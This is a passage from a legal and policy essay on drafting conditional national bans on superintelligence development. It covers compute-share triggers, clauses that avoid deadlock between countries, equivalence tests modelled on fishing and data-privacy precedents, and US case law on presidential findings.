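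That arrangement would not last. If China's share dropped to 13 percent, the rest of the world would hold 87 percent and the halt could start without China. American export controls on chips are meant to hold down China's supply, so the United States could remove China's veto without intending to. A government that conceals a large cluster also lowers its measured share, and the ban might then take effect elsewhere while that cluster is still running.

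It is also unclear which country some computing power should count toward. American companies have been building data centers in the UAE, which would count as Emirati by location and American by ownership. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain matters far more for its researchers than for its 2 percent of computing power. The Kyoto Protocol's drafters avoided arguments about measurement by fixing the 1990 figures in a table. A similar table of computing power would be out of date within a year or two because AI companies buy chips so quickly, and until then it would only be a roundabout way of naming the United States and China.

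A threshold set as a share works best when there is a reason for the particular figure. One example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states. A presidential candidate needs 270 of the country's 538 electoral votes to win, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins there. Members of the compact promise to give theirs to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once the members together hold a majority of the electoral votes, which is enough to decide the election whatever the other states do.

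Virginia joined in April 2026, which brought the compact to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, according to NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026). The total had not changed by late November, according to Worcester's *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote* (2026). Democrats won full control of five more state governments that month. Those states hold 61 electoral votes, enough to bring the compact to 283, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Electoral College May Be The Next Victim Of The 2026 Midterms* (2026). Michigan, Pennsylvania and at least two of the other three would have to join by 20 July 2028 for the compact to affect the next presidential election. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said there is "no doubt" that the Justice Department would challenge the compact.

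Kamala Harris carried every member state of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in 2024. The willing states joined first, and after twenty years the compact still needs states where the parties are evenly matched before it can take effect. Conditional halt laws could build up in the same way, in countries that have no advanced laboratory and give up nothing by passing them, without anyone stopping work on superintelligence.

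AI may have an equivalent of the 270 votes. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if a coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, no outside country would realistically be able to produce the most advanced AI hardware. That points to the countries in the chip supply chain, namely Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, where two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are based. Britain and the UAE would not be on the list.

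The halt needs Taiwan or the Netherlands to control exports more than it needs them to ban laboratories. A clause could therefore require a prohibition from China and export controls from the supplier countries. The threshold would be less exact than the compact's, since countries outside the coalition could keep using the chips they already had until the chips wore out.

### What the listed countries must have done

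Signing is the easiest act to check but proves the least, because a government can sign a treaty or joint declaration without changing its domestic law. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and have gone thirty years without ratifying it. If an American halt law treated a signature as enough, it could bind American companies immediately, even if China had signed without restricting its own companies.

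Enactment means more, because a legislature or ruler must have adopted a text. The law may still never come into force, as with the cap on care costs in Britain. Requiring the foreign law to be in force solves that problem, but a law in force can still have little content, as ControlAI's draft would until the Home Secretary made the regulations it depends on.

Testing whether the other country enforces its ban comes closest to the real concern. People who think any superintelligence would be a catastrophe care about what laboratories do, and a foreign statute matters to them only as evidence of that. The history of nuclear testing supports them to some extent. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's organization, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Most of this decline came without a binding treaty, and in the United States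 it began with a 1992 law that restricted testing. A clause that required American ratification of the treaty would not have been satisfied at any point in those decades.

If a Chinese ban, for example, takes effect only after an American one does, Chinese police will have nothing to enforce beforehand, so an American law that required proof of enforcement first would never take effect. It makes more sense for a ban to begin once the other country has passed its law, and to continue only if that country enforces it.

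### Two laws that wait for each other

If two countries both use wording like Norton's, each country's ban takes effect only once the other's is in force, so neither starts. Officials in each country would correctly find that the other had no ban in force. The laws would also allow both bans to be in force, but neither provides a way to reach that point.

Three countries can also deadlock, if A waits for B, B for C and C for A. An unconditional law ends the deadlock only if the country that enacts it is part of the loop. If Britain enacted ControlAI's draft, the United States and China could still be waiting for each other, since neither would have been waiting for Britain alone.

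Counting a foreign law as action once it is enacted would end the deadlock. But B's law may contain another condition, perhaps that Russia must also act or that a minister must first make an order. Until that condition was met, B's laboratories would carry on after A's had halted.

A should therefore count B's law only if nothing holds it back except a condition that A's own law would satisfy. The popular vote compact uses a similar idea. Its text, on the website of National Popular Vote, the campaign behind it, requires that states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted the agreement "in substantially the same form" and that those enactments have taken effect. An enactment can take effect while the agreement itself is dormant. The compact is already in the Delaware Code, for example, with a note that it applies only after notice that it governs a presidential election.

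Certification can bring the deadlock back. If each law also requires an official finding, the American president may wait for a finding in Beijing while Beijing waits for one in Washington. Each official should therefore be able to make a finding about the other country's enacted text, and the last finding should set a common starting date. An American clause with Britain and the UAE as possible third countries might read:

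> "(1) Section 2 takes effect 60 days after the later of (a) the President's finding that China, and either the United Kingdom or the United Arab Emirates, have adopted an equivalent prohibition, and (b) the last corresponding finding that the laws of those countries require.
>
> (2) A country has adopted an equivalent prohibition if the prohibition is in force, or if the country has enacted it and it would be in force but for a condition that this Act and the prohibitions of the other countries counted under subsection (1) would satisfy.
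>
> (3) From two years after enactment, subsection (1) applies as if it named China alone."

Under this wording the country that legislates first takes no risk, because its ban does not take effect until the others have passed theirs. Suppose the United States enacts the clause in March, China enacts a matching law in September and Britain enacts one in November. Each country's ban then needs only findings about the other two to take effect. If the last of the three findings comes on 20 December, all three bans start on 18 February.

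The lists have to be compatible, though. If China's law also required India to act, subsection (2) would not count China's law, and the American ban would stay dormant until India had passed a law as well. In effect, each country can add names to the others' lists. Governments that want a joint halt would do well to agree on the lists before any of them legislates.

### Adding a deadline

Subsection (3) is included because a condition without a time limit can stay unmet for decades. The test-ban negotiators nearly had one. On 20 June 1996 Ramaker proposed that if all the listed states had not ratified within five years, the treaty could start with 75 ratifications. Any ratifying state could ask for a conference, which could bring the treaty into effect by a two-thirds majority, and a state that disagreed could defer its own membership. The treaty has 179 ratifications to date, more than twice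 the 75 in that proposal.

Russia and Britain rejected the proposal outright. The treaty instead provides for conferences that look for ways to speed up ratification but probably cannot waive the list of required ratifiers. Some delegates called them "handwringing" conferences. The CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration* (2025), prepared for the September 2025 conference, conceded that the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear".

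Russia and Britain reasonably feared that a waiver could bind them while other nuclear powers remained free. A halt law can address that fear by limiting what the deadline waives. In the clause above, the deadline waives the requirement to act for Britain or the UAE but never for China, so neither of the smaller countries gains much by holding out for concessions.

The deadline could also apply to China, but the options all have drawbacks. If the ban started anyway after two years, China could get an American halt by doing nothing. If the Act expired instead, an undecided Chinese government would have some reason to act in time, but one that wanted to race would lose nothing by ignoring the deadline. The American sponsors would then have to win the votes again, just after China had turned down their offer.

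## Deciding whether another country's law is equivalent

If a trigger clause requires China to adopt "an equivalent prohibition" first, an official has to decide whether the Chinese law is equivalent. The two laws will never match exactly, because they would define superintelligence differently, set different limits on computing power and punish different people. The official could therefore always justify refusing by pointing to a difference, or approving by calling the differences minor.

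The strictest equivalence test requires the same text, as the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact does when it counts only laws "in substantially the same form". That suits American states, which share a constitution and a legal vocabulary, but would hardly suit the United States and China. A looser test requires the same effect. The loosest requires only that the foreign law be adequate, meaning that it meets some minimum. Governments have applied such tests to each other's laws for decades, mostly to laws on fishing and personal data, and the word a legislature chose for the test has had surprisingly little effect on the results.

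### What "comparable" and "adequate" came to mean

Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, so the United States requires its trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, grids that let a turtle escape. Section 609 of US Public Law 101-162, passed in 1989, pushes foreign fleets to do the same by barring imports of wild-caught shrimp from any country that the executive has not certified to Congress that year. According to the State Department's notice in the Federal Register (2026), a country can qualify if it has a turtle program "comparable" to the American one and its boats catch turtles at a comparable average rate, or if its fishing poses no threat to turtles.

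During the 1990s the State Department interpreted "comparable" to mean practically identical, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict trade to protect turtles but condemned how it had done so. American officials had demanded essentially the same program from every country, regardless of local conditions. They had turned away shrimp from boats that used the devices if the boats' home country wasn't certified. They had given countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt, but the Asian complainants only about four months. They had also negotiated a turtle treaty with governments in the Americas without seriously trying to reach one in Asia. Countries that were denied certification had no chance to be heard or to appeal, and received no written reasons.

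The State Department revised its guidelines in July 1999 to let a different program qualify if it was "comparable in effectiveness". Malaysia objected again, and in October 2001 the Appellate Body sided with the United States. It accepted the new test because the test allowed other methods, and it held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement. Congress had not amended section 609 itself. A drafter who means "comparable in effectiveness" should write those words into the statute, along with the hearing, the written reasons and the time to comply.

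Of the 36 countries on the April 2026 shrimp list, only 12 have a comparable program. Another 16 have shrimping grounds only in cold water, where boats seldom meet turtles, and eight use small boats with hand-hauled nets or other methods that don't harm turtles. A halt law with an export condition could likewise certify countries that pose little risk without requiring them to have a comparable law. Fiji, for example, could buy a few servers without first banning superintelligence. A country would have to lose this certification if it built a large data center.

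The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, uses a weaker-sounding word than "equivalent". Under Article 45, personal data can flow freely to a country that offers "an adequate level of protection". The European Commission examines the country's laws and regulators, takes an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national privacy regulators, and needs the approval of a committee of member states. It must then review the decision at least every four years. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent", and it has used that test ever since (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*). Courts may therefore require more of a foreign law than the legislature's wording suggests.

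The largest recent round of findings came under an American law that bans imports of fish caught by methods that kill or seriously injure marine mammals beyond US standards. In September 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service ruled on about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations, according to its *Implementation of Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions* (2025). Every fishery passed in 89 nations, only some passed in 34, and none passed in eight. The other four nations never applied. The agency refused 240 fisheries in all, fewer than one in ten, according to its *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*.

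The agency required each government to supply evidence, including copies of its laws, its monitoring programs and yearly numbers of deaths, and then added what it could find elsewhere. Because it judged each fishery separately, a country could lose access to the American market for one catch and keep it for others. An export condition in a halt law could similarly approve individual data centers that accept inspection. That would spare careful operators in a country without a ban, but it would also weaken their government's reason to pass a ban.

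### Officials who do not want to certify

Congress ordered the marine mammal ban in 1972, but the government first applied it fully in 2025, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick* (2026). The statute said that the Secretary of the Treasury "shall ban" the imports, but it set no date for deciding which ones. The agency issued rules only in 2016, after a lawsuit, and gave foreign fleets a "one-time only" exemption of five years, which it then extended by four. It made its findings after environmental groups sued again and settled.

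Companies that would lose money from a finding can also influence it. When the agency refused swimming crab from Indonesia, Vietnam, Sri Lanka and the Philippines, American importers sued within weeks. One of them, Phillips Foods, told the court that it earned nearly $180 million a year from crab and other seafood tied to those fisheries, according to WBOC's *Eastern Shore seafood companies say potential crab import bans could threaten jobs*. The agency agreed to reconsider, and in May 2026 it approved every country but the Philippines. The importers had a serious argument that the agency had looked for American-style rules instead of results for dolphins and whales, and new evidence may well have justified the reversal. Still, the reconsideration came out of their lawsuit, and chip makers would have far more at stake in a finding about China than the importers had in this one.

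A whaling case shows how much discretion a vague test gives the official who applies it. Two American statutes required the Secretary of Commerce to certify any country whose nationals were fishing in a way that would "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation agreement. Under the later statute, certification automatically cut the country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half. Japan kept hunting sperm whales after the International Whaling Commission had set a quota of zero. In 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would end commercial whaling by 1988 and that the Secretary would not certify it.

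Conservation groups sued, and two lower courts ordered the Secretary to certify Japan. In Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society (1986) the Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to four. The statutes did not define "diminish the effectiveness" or specify that every catch above a quota qualified, so the majority accepted the Secretary's reading. The dissenters thought that Congress had made the penalty automatic to take this choice away from him.

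The Secretary's bargain arguably achieved more than the penalty would have. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988, though by then it had begun killing whales under an exemption for research. The drafters of a halt law might want to leave room for such a bargain. If they don't, the test should consist of facts that an official can only confirm or deny, such as whether the foreign law covers military projects, and the statute should say that those facts are enough to decide equivalence.

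Governments do seem able to settle narrow factual questions about each other even when relations are bad. Despite the two countries' other disputes, the US State Department certified Russia on its 2026 shrimp list because Russia's shrimping grounds are too cold for turtles.

### Courts that reopen the finding

The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down a European Commission finding that personal data sent to the United States was adequately protected. The Commission approved the first data agreement, Safe Harbour, in 2000. The court annulled that approval in 2015, after Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's transfers of his data. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until a second Schrems case ended it in 2020. The court objected to American surveillance law and to Europeans' lack of legal remedies against it, according to *US Supreme Court just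 blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, a statement by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded.

The Commission approved the present arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. President Biden had created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, sued, arguing that this court was not independent and that American bulk collection of data was unlawful. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and he appealed that October. As of 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled, and the framework had more than 3,700 participants (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

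EU judges assess a decision on the facts at the time of its adoption, so the General Court assessed US safeguards as they stood in July 2023. In January 2025 the US government removed three of the five members of the board that reviews the framework's safeguards, leaving it without a quorum (Satish 2026, *Third Time's the Charm?*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the president could dismiss without cause a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework. noyb, which wants the framework withdrawn, counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC's independence. EU and US officials said at a privacy conference that the ruling did not threaten the framework's core functions (Duball), but the European Data Protection Board has asked the Commission to reassess the framework.

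Campaigners asked the United States in 2019 to ban fish from New Zealand waters where nets kill the rare Māui dolphin. A U.S. court imposed a ban in November 2022, and lifted it after the U.S. fisheries agency found New Zealand's rules comparable to U.S. rules in January 2024. In August 2025 the U.S. Court of International Trade threw out that finding in *Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2025). The judge called the agency's seven-page memorandum "cursory". New Zealand had answered "no" on the application form when asked whether it had a regulation aimed at bringing accidental deaths close to zero, and the agency had not addressed that answer.

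By then the agency had prepared new findings, which made the old case moot, so the campaigners had to start again. In July 2026 the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) refused them an emergency ban but let the new case proceed. The campaigners say New Zealand has put off protecting the dolphins because it expects each new finding to make the previous lawsuit moot.

Annulling an equivalence finding would do more damage under a halt law than under a law on fish imports. When the European court ended Privacy Shield, companies could still use standard contracts to transfer their data. If an American court annulled the finding that China's ban was equivalent two years after American laboratories had stopped, the American ban might be treated as never having taken effect, and any prosecution under it could collapse. In the New Zealand case, the government asked the judge to leave the finding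 in place while the agency reconsidered it, and she declined. A halt law can address this in advance by giving challengers 60 days to sue and providing that a defective finding stands until the official replaces it. The official will also need to compile a far better record than seven pages.

### Whether anyone enforces the foreign law

Both American fishing tests depend, at least in principle, on more than the text of another country's law. Section 609 compares the rates at which boats catch turtles. The State Department suspended Peru from June 2025 because Peru's program was no longer comparable, according to the Federal Register (2025). The fisheries agency withdrew its approval of some Mexican gillnet fisheries in 2019, when Mexico could not show that it had "implemented and enforced" rules to protect the vaquita, a porpoise close to extinction.

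Grenada had an easier time. It lost its American seafood market on 1 January 2026 for lack of a law against killing marine mammals in fishing operations. It had passed one the month before, and in March the agency approved all its fisheries, although Grenada's monitoring programs were still under development, according to WIC News' *U.S. reopens Seafood Market to Grenada following marine protection reforms*. This was reasonable for an island with no recorded marine mammal landings in 30 years, but approving a country with a leading AI laboratory on the same basis would be reckless. The data center bill in the U.S. Senate would nevertheless accept any comparable law "in effect", enforced or not.

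Most of the doubt about a halt concerns China, for good reasons. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and cannot easily overrule a company that senior officials favor. Local governments do much of the enforcement, and they gain jobs, investment and prestige from successful local firms. In the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their factories. China also tends to enforce its AI rules in campaigns, and observers have called this enforcement selective.

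Yet the pollution campaign worked better once Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed local authorities. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, one of the country's most powerful technology companies, two days before trading was due to start. China also lets International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit some civil nuclear plants, and its nuclear regulators are generally competent but not independent. An equivalence test that required an independent regulator, as the EU's does, would probably rule China out regardless of what its laboratories were doing.

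Cryptocurrency mining may be the closest comparison, because it also needs large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. China ordered a crackdown on mining in May 2021. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that the country's share of global Bitcoin mining fell from nearly half to almost nothing by July, then recovered to about a fifth by September, with much of it apparently in hiding. A certification issued in July that mining had stopped would have been out of date by September. Large AI training runs should be harder to hide than scattered mining machines, but the episode is a strong argument for renewing a finding of equivalence at short intervals.

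In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, which wants an international halt, collected only encouraging statements from China. These are evidence that Beijing might pass a law, but little evidence of how it would treat a national champion that broke one.

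Chinese officials would have similar questions about an American ban. The protections that Europeans rely on rest partly on an executive order, which a president can change at any time. A Chinese certifier who had followed that dispute would want the ban in a statute and would ask whether the president could decline to prosecute violations.

### A checklist for a foreign ban

A halt law can list in a schedule what the official must examine, and require a published answer on each item.

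| Item | What the foreign law should do | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the ban | Cover development itself, including research that a laboratory never releases | It controls only products on sale to the public |
| Computing threshold | Set a number and state which computing counts toward it | Developers can split one project into several smaller runs |
| Penalties | Cost a laboratory and its managers more than they could gain | A large company could pay the fines as a business expense |
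| State and military projects | Bind them on the same terms as companies | It exempts work for national security |
| Inspection | Let inspectors enter data centers and examine records | Companies only report on themselves |
| Evidence of enforcement | Produce a yearly record of visits, closures and refused permits | It has no staff, budget or regulations |

Some items on the checklist matter more than others. Equivalent laws can have very different penalties, because the threat of losing a Party post may deter a Chinese manager as much as prison deters an American one. An exemption for the army should count for much more, because it would permit the project that the other side fears most. The domestic law should also pass the checklist, since Congress could hardly insist that China bind its military while exempting the Pentagon.

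Evidence of enforcement belongs in the yearly renewal, once there is a ban to enforce. A year without prosecutions may mean that every laboratory obeyed or that nobody checked, so the number of inspections matters more than the number of convictions. A checklist cannot settle whether military sites comply. Officials would depend on secret intelligence, which they could not publish as grounds for their decision and might struggle to defend in court.

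The definition itself can be short:

> "A foreign prohibition is equivalent if it is comparable in effectiveness to section 2 in preventing the conduct listed in Schedule 2, whether or not it uses the same means."

### Two laws with different thresholds

Suppose Country A forbids training an AI system with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and counts only the main training run. Country B sets its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but counts all the computing that goes into a system, including experiments and training after the main run. The laws are otherwise identical.

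A and B each permit some projects that the other forbids, although B's law fails a same-text test and looks much weaker if only the numbers are compared. A laboratory that trains a system in a single run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, with little training before or after, breaks A's law but obeys B's. Another laboratory that uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations in the main run and then 2 × 10²⁶ in further training obeys A's law but breaks B's. This second project, which A allows, uses about four times as much computing as the first.

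The difference between the two limits also matters less for a large laboratory than it seems to. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaches 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about a month. A lower limit would add little safety if B has such clusters and no inspectors, and the higher limit may be good enough if B has inspectors in every large data center.

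How much the difference matters depends on why a country wants the condition. Legislators in A who fear losing a race will object that B's companies can lawfully build systems with a main run ten times larger, and they would want B to lower its limit or A to raise its own. Legislators who fear a catastrophe will care whether anything below 10²⁶ could be dangerous, and the answer doesn't depend on A's limit. They can accept B's law if experts think its limit is safe.

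An official applying the definition above could reasonably approve or refuse B's law. The drafter can remove most of that doubt by putting the counting rule and an upper limit in the schedule, for example by accepting any threshold up to 10²⁶ if the foreign law counts all the computing in a project.

The upper limit will then need regular review, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a run of 10²⁶ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁶ today. But if A lowers its own limit and the test refers to section 2 "as amended", B's law may stop being equivalent even though B has changed nothing. The schedule should fix the standard as it stood when B's law was first found equivalent, and require that B get notice and about a year to match any stricter standard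 before it applies.

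## Letting the US President find that the condition is met

Congress may pass a ban that takes effect when the President finds that other countries have acted. American lawyers call this contingent legislation, meaning that Congress writes a rule that starts or stops operating when someone else determines a fact. The Supreme Court upheld such a law in 1813, and even the justices most opposed to giving the executive lawmaking power accept the arrangement. The bigger risks are that a President makes the finding on bad evidence or never makes it, and courts can do little about either.

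### A trigger set off by a false assurance

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France issued edicts under which they seized neutral ships that traded with the other, and American merchants lost vessels to both. In March 1809 Congress banned imports from both countries. If either revoked its edicts, the President could proclaim this and trade with that country could resume.

The first finding under this law was mistaken. In April 1809 President James Madison proclaimed that Britain had revoked its edicts, relying on an arrangement with David Erskine, the British minister in Washington. The British government disowned the arrangement, and Madison had to withdraw his proclamation, according to the statement of facts in the Supreme Court case *The Aurora v. United States*.

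The 1809 law expired on 1 May 1810. On the same day Congress replaced it with a law known as Macon's Bill No. 2, which reopened trade. If either country revoked its edicts before 3 March 1811, so that they "cease to violate the neutral commerce of the United States", the President was to declare that fact by proclamation. If the other country did not follow within three months, the main import bans of 1809 would take effect again, but only against that country.

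Napoleon took up the offer on 5 August 1810, when his foreign minister, the Duke of Cadore, wrote to the American minister in Paris that France had revoked its decrees and that they would have no effect after 1 November. The letter made this conditional on Britain withdrawing its own edicts or the United States making Britain respect American rights. The same day, Napoleon signed a secret order to confiscate American ships that France had already seized.

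Madison proclaimed on 2 November that France had revoked its edicts, one day after the revocation was due to take effect. He could not have known what French officials had done, because news took weeks to cross the Atlantic (his own proclamation was not known in Liverpool until 13 December). France went on seizing American ships. Britain thought the revocation was a sham and kept its own edicts, so the import bans revived against it on 2 February 1811. The dispute helped lead the United States to declare war in June 1812, five days before Britain withdrew its edicts. Some historians think Madison saw through the Cadore letter and used it anyway to put pressure on Britain.

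The brig Aurora sailed from Liverpool on 16 December 1810, three days after the news arrived there, and reached New Orleans in February, after the bans had revived. Officials seized its cargo. Robert Burnside of New Orleans claimed the goods, and his lawyers argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The government's lawyers answered that Congress had only decided what would count as proof of a fact.

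The Supreme Court agreed with the government in February 1813. In *Cargo of Brig Aurora v. United States*, Justice Johnson saw no reason why Congress should not revive the 1809 law "either expressly or conditionally, as their judgment should direct". He did not discuss whether France had really revoked its decrees. The ruling established that trigger clauses are constitutional, but France probably had not revoked the decrees, and a merchant lost his goods because the President found that it had.

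The condition in Macon's Bill was sensible because it concerned the effect of the edicts and not just their wording. But the section set no standard of evidence and gave the President no procedure for withdrawing a mistaken finding. Congress had to pass another law in March 1811. That law kept the bans on Britain in force until Britain revoked its edicts, whatever France did, and exempted American-owned goods on American ships that had left British ports before 2 February.

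A halt law could fail in the same way. Suppose China's foreign ministry writes that China will prohibit superintelligence from 1 November, on the understanding that Washington lifts its chip controls. A President who certified based on that letter would stop American laboratories while Chinese ones continued. The statute should require the text of an enacted law and rule out assurances that depend on further American concessions. It should also make the President withdraw the finding if the assurance proves false during the 60-day wait proposed earlier.

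### Facts, tariffs and cancelled laws

Congress kept using the device for trade. Under an 1815 Act, certain extra duties would end for a country once the President was satisfied that it had abolished its own discriminatory duties. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), lists a dozen presidential proclamations issued under such laws between 1818 and 1837, starting with one for the German city of Bremen.

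The McKinley Tariff of 1890 went further because it relied on the President's judgment as well as on facts. It let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. If the President decided that a country exporting them taxed American goods at rates he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend free entry for that country's products. Importers, including the Chicago store Marshall Field & Co., argued that this gave him legislative power. The Supreme Court disagreed in Field v. Clark (1892), holding that his task was only to "ascertain and declare the event" on which Congress had made its policy depend. Two justices thought the section did give him that power.

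In J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States (1928), an importer challenged a duty that the President had raised from four to six cents a pound on barium dioxide. Congress had set the original rate but told the President to adjust duties, within limits, to equalize American and foreign costs of production. Chief Justice William Howard Taft's opinion upheld the law because it gave the President an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts still use that phrase as the test of whether Congress has kept the lawmaking power for itself.

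Clinton v. City of New York (1998) went the other way. The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 let the President sign a bill and then, within five days, cancel individual spending items or tax breaks in it. The Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three, since the Constitution gives the President no power to amend a statute on his own. The government had relied on Field v. Clark, and Justice John Paul Stevens gave three reasons why the tariff case was different:

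- The tariff suspension depended on something that happened after Congress had legislated, whereas a President who cancelled an item within five days was looking at the same facts as Congress had.

- Once the President found that a foreign tariff was unreasonable, he had a duty to suspend. Under the 1996 Act he could choose whether to cancel.

- A President who suspended the tariff exemption was carrying out Congress's policy, and one who cancelled an item was rejecting it.

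A suspension clause in a halt law is safe by all three measures if the ban must stop applying once the President finds that China has repealed its own ban. The clause would be less safe if the President could lift the ban whenever he thought the national interest required it. Congress writes waivers like that into sanctions laws, where the President has more leeway because they concern foreign relations. In a domestic criminal law, such a waiver would look more like a cancellation, and it would let any President who disliked the ban end it.

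### What the present justices accept

The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating legislative power, both in 1935, as the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes. The Court seemed ready to become stricter in Gundy v. United States (2019), when four justices signaled support for reviving the limits on delegation. It still upheld the law in that case, which let the Attorney General decide how far a register of sex offenders applied to people convicted before the law passed.

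A stricter nondelegation doctrine would not threaten a well-drafted trigger clause. Justice Neil Gorsuch made the fullest modern argument for such a doctrine in his Gundy dissent, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Thomas joined. He accepted that once Congress has made a rule for private conduct, it may let the rule's application depend on facts that the executive finds, and he used the Aurora as an example.

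The Supreme Court has not revived the nondelegation doctrine. In June 2025 the Supreme Court (2025) upheld a system under which the Federal Communications Commission sets how much telephone companies pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. Congress had set no cap on the charge, which was 25.2 percent of certain revenues in the first quarter of 2022. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, kept the intelligible principle test, which requires Congress to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the power it gives. Congress must give more guidance when the power affects the whole national economy, as a halt on advanced AI certainly would. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, lower courts may further develop the idea that broader powers need more guidance. A vague halt law would therefore carry some risk even now.

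Learning Resources, decided on 20 February 2026, concerned how clearly Congress must grant a power. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" importation during a declared emergency. The Court held, six to three, that the Act did not authorize any tariffs. Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an official who claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The other three in the majority reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

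No justice relied on the rule against delegation in that case, but Gorsuch discussed its history. He described how early Congresses set trade policy and left the executive to find facts, such as "what other countries' trade policies were at any given moment". A law that left the President to determine whether China had banned superintelligence would divide the work in almost exactly the same way.

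### A foreign trigger for a domestic ban

Supreme Court justices disagree about how much more discretion Congress may give the President when a law concerns foreign affairs. In United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936), the Court upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. It reasoned that Congress may give the President more discretion in foreign affairs than in domestic ones.

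Justice Brett Kavanaugh reads that principle broadly. In his dissent in Learning Resources, which Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito joined, he argued that the limits on delegation are looser in foreign affairs and that the major questions doctrine does not apply there. Gorsuch would relax the rules only where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as commanding the armed forces or negotiating treaties. Thomas thinks Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign commerce, but may never delegate the power to make rules under which people lose their life, liberty or property.

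A conditional halt law does not fit neatly into either category, because a foreign government's conduct triggers it but its penalties fall on American companies and their staff for work they do in the United States. The President can negotiate an AI treaty on his own authority, but he has no inherent power to make research a crime. Under Gorsuch's and Thomas's approaches, the ban would therefore be ordinary domestic legislation. Kavanaugh might treat it as foreign policy, though he classed tariffs that way partly because they do not apply to goods produced in America.

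The drafter should therefore assume that the ban's connection to foreign affairs will not justify a broader delegation to the President. The statute itself should contain the prohibition, the definition of superintelligence and the penalties, leaving the President to decide only whether the foreign condition is met. A clause allowing him to "take appropriate measures on AI development" after that finding would invite the objection that defeated the tariffs. An export condition on AI chips can give him more discretion because it regulates foreign commerce, and all three approaches would probably allow him wide discretion over which countries qualify.

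Opponents may also object that a trigger clause lets China decide when an American law begins. The best answer is that the 1815 Act and the McKinley Tariff both let a foreign government change an American's tax bill by changing its own duties, but Congress still chose the rule and the event that triggered it. The objection would be stronger if the American ban copied whatever definition China adopted, or automatically followed later changes to Chinese law.

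### Writing the finding into the statute

A finding about another country's law is partly a judgment, which is a weakness if the Court does become stricter about delegation. Whether China has enacted a prohibition is a fact. Whether that prohibition is "comparable in effectiveness" is closer to the McKinley Tariff's "unequal and unreasonable", the wording to which two justices objected in 1892. The checklist proposed earlier for testing a foreign ban helps here too, since it splits the judgment into questions with yes or no answers. The duty could read:

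> "(1) Within 90 days after a listed country enacts a prohibition on developing superintelligence, the Secretary of Commerce shall determine whether it meets each item in Schedule 2.
>
> (2) If it meets every item, the Secretary shall certify that the country has adopted an equivalent prohibition.
>
> (3) The Secretary shall publish each determination, with the text of the foreign law and the reasons, and shall send it to Congress on the same day."

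The clause uses "shall" for two duties. Subsection (1) requires the Secretary to decide by a set date, and subsection (2) requires the Secretary to act on the findings. If subsection (2) used "may", the Secretary could find that China had met every condition and still not bring the ban into force. The duty to act on the finding was also one of the features that distinguished the law in Field v. Clark from the line item veto.

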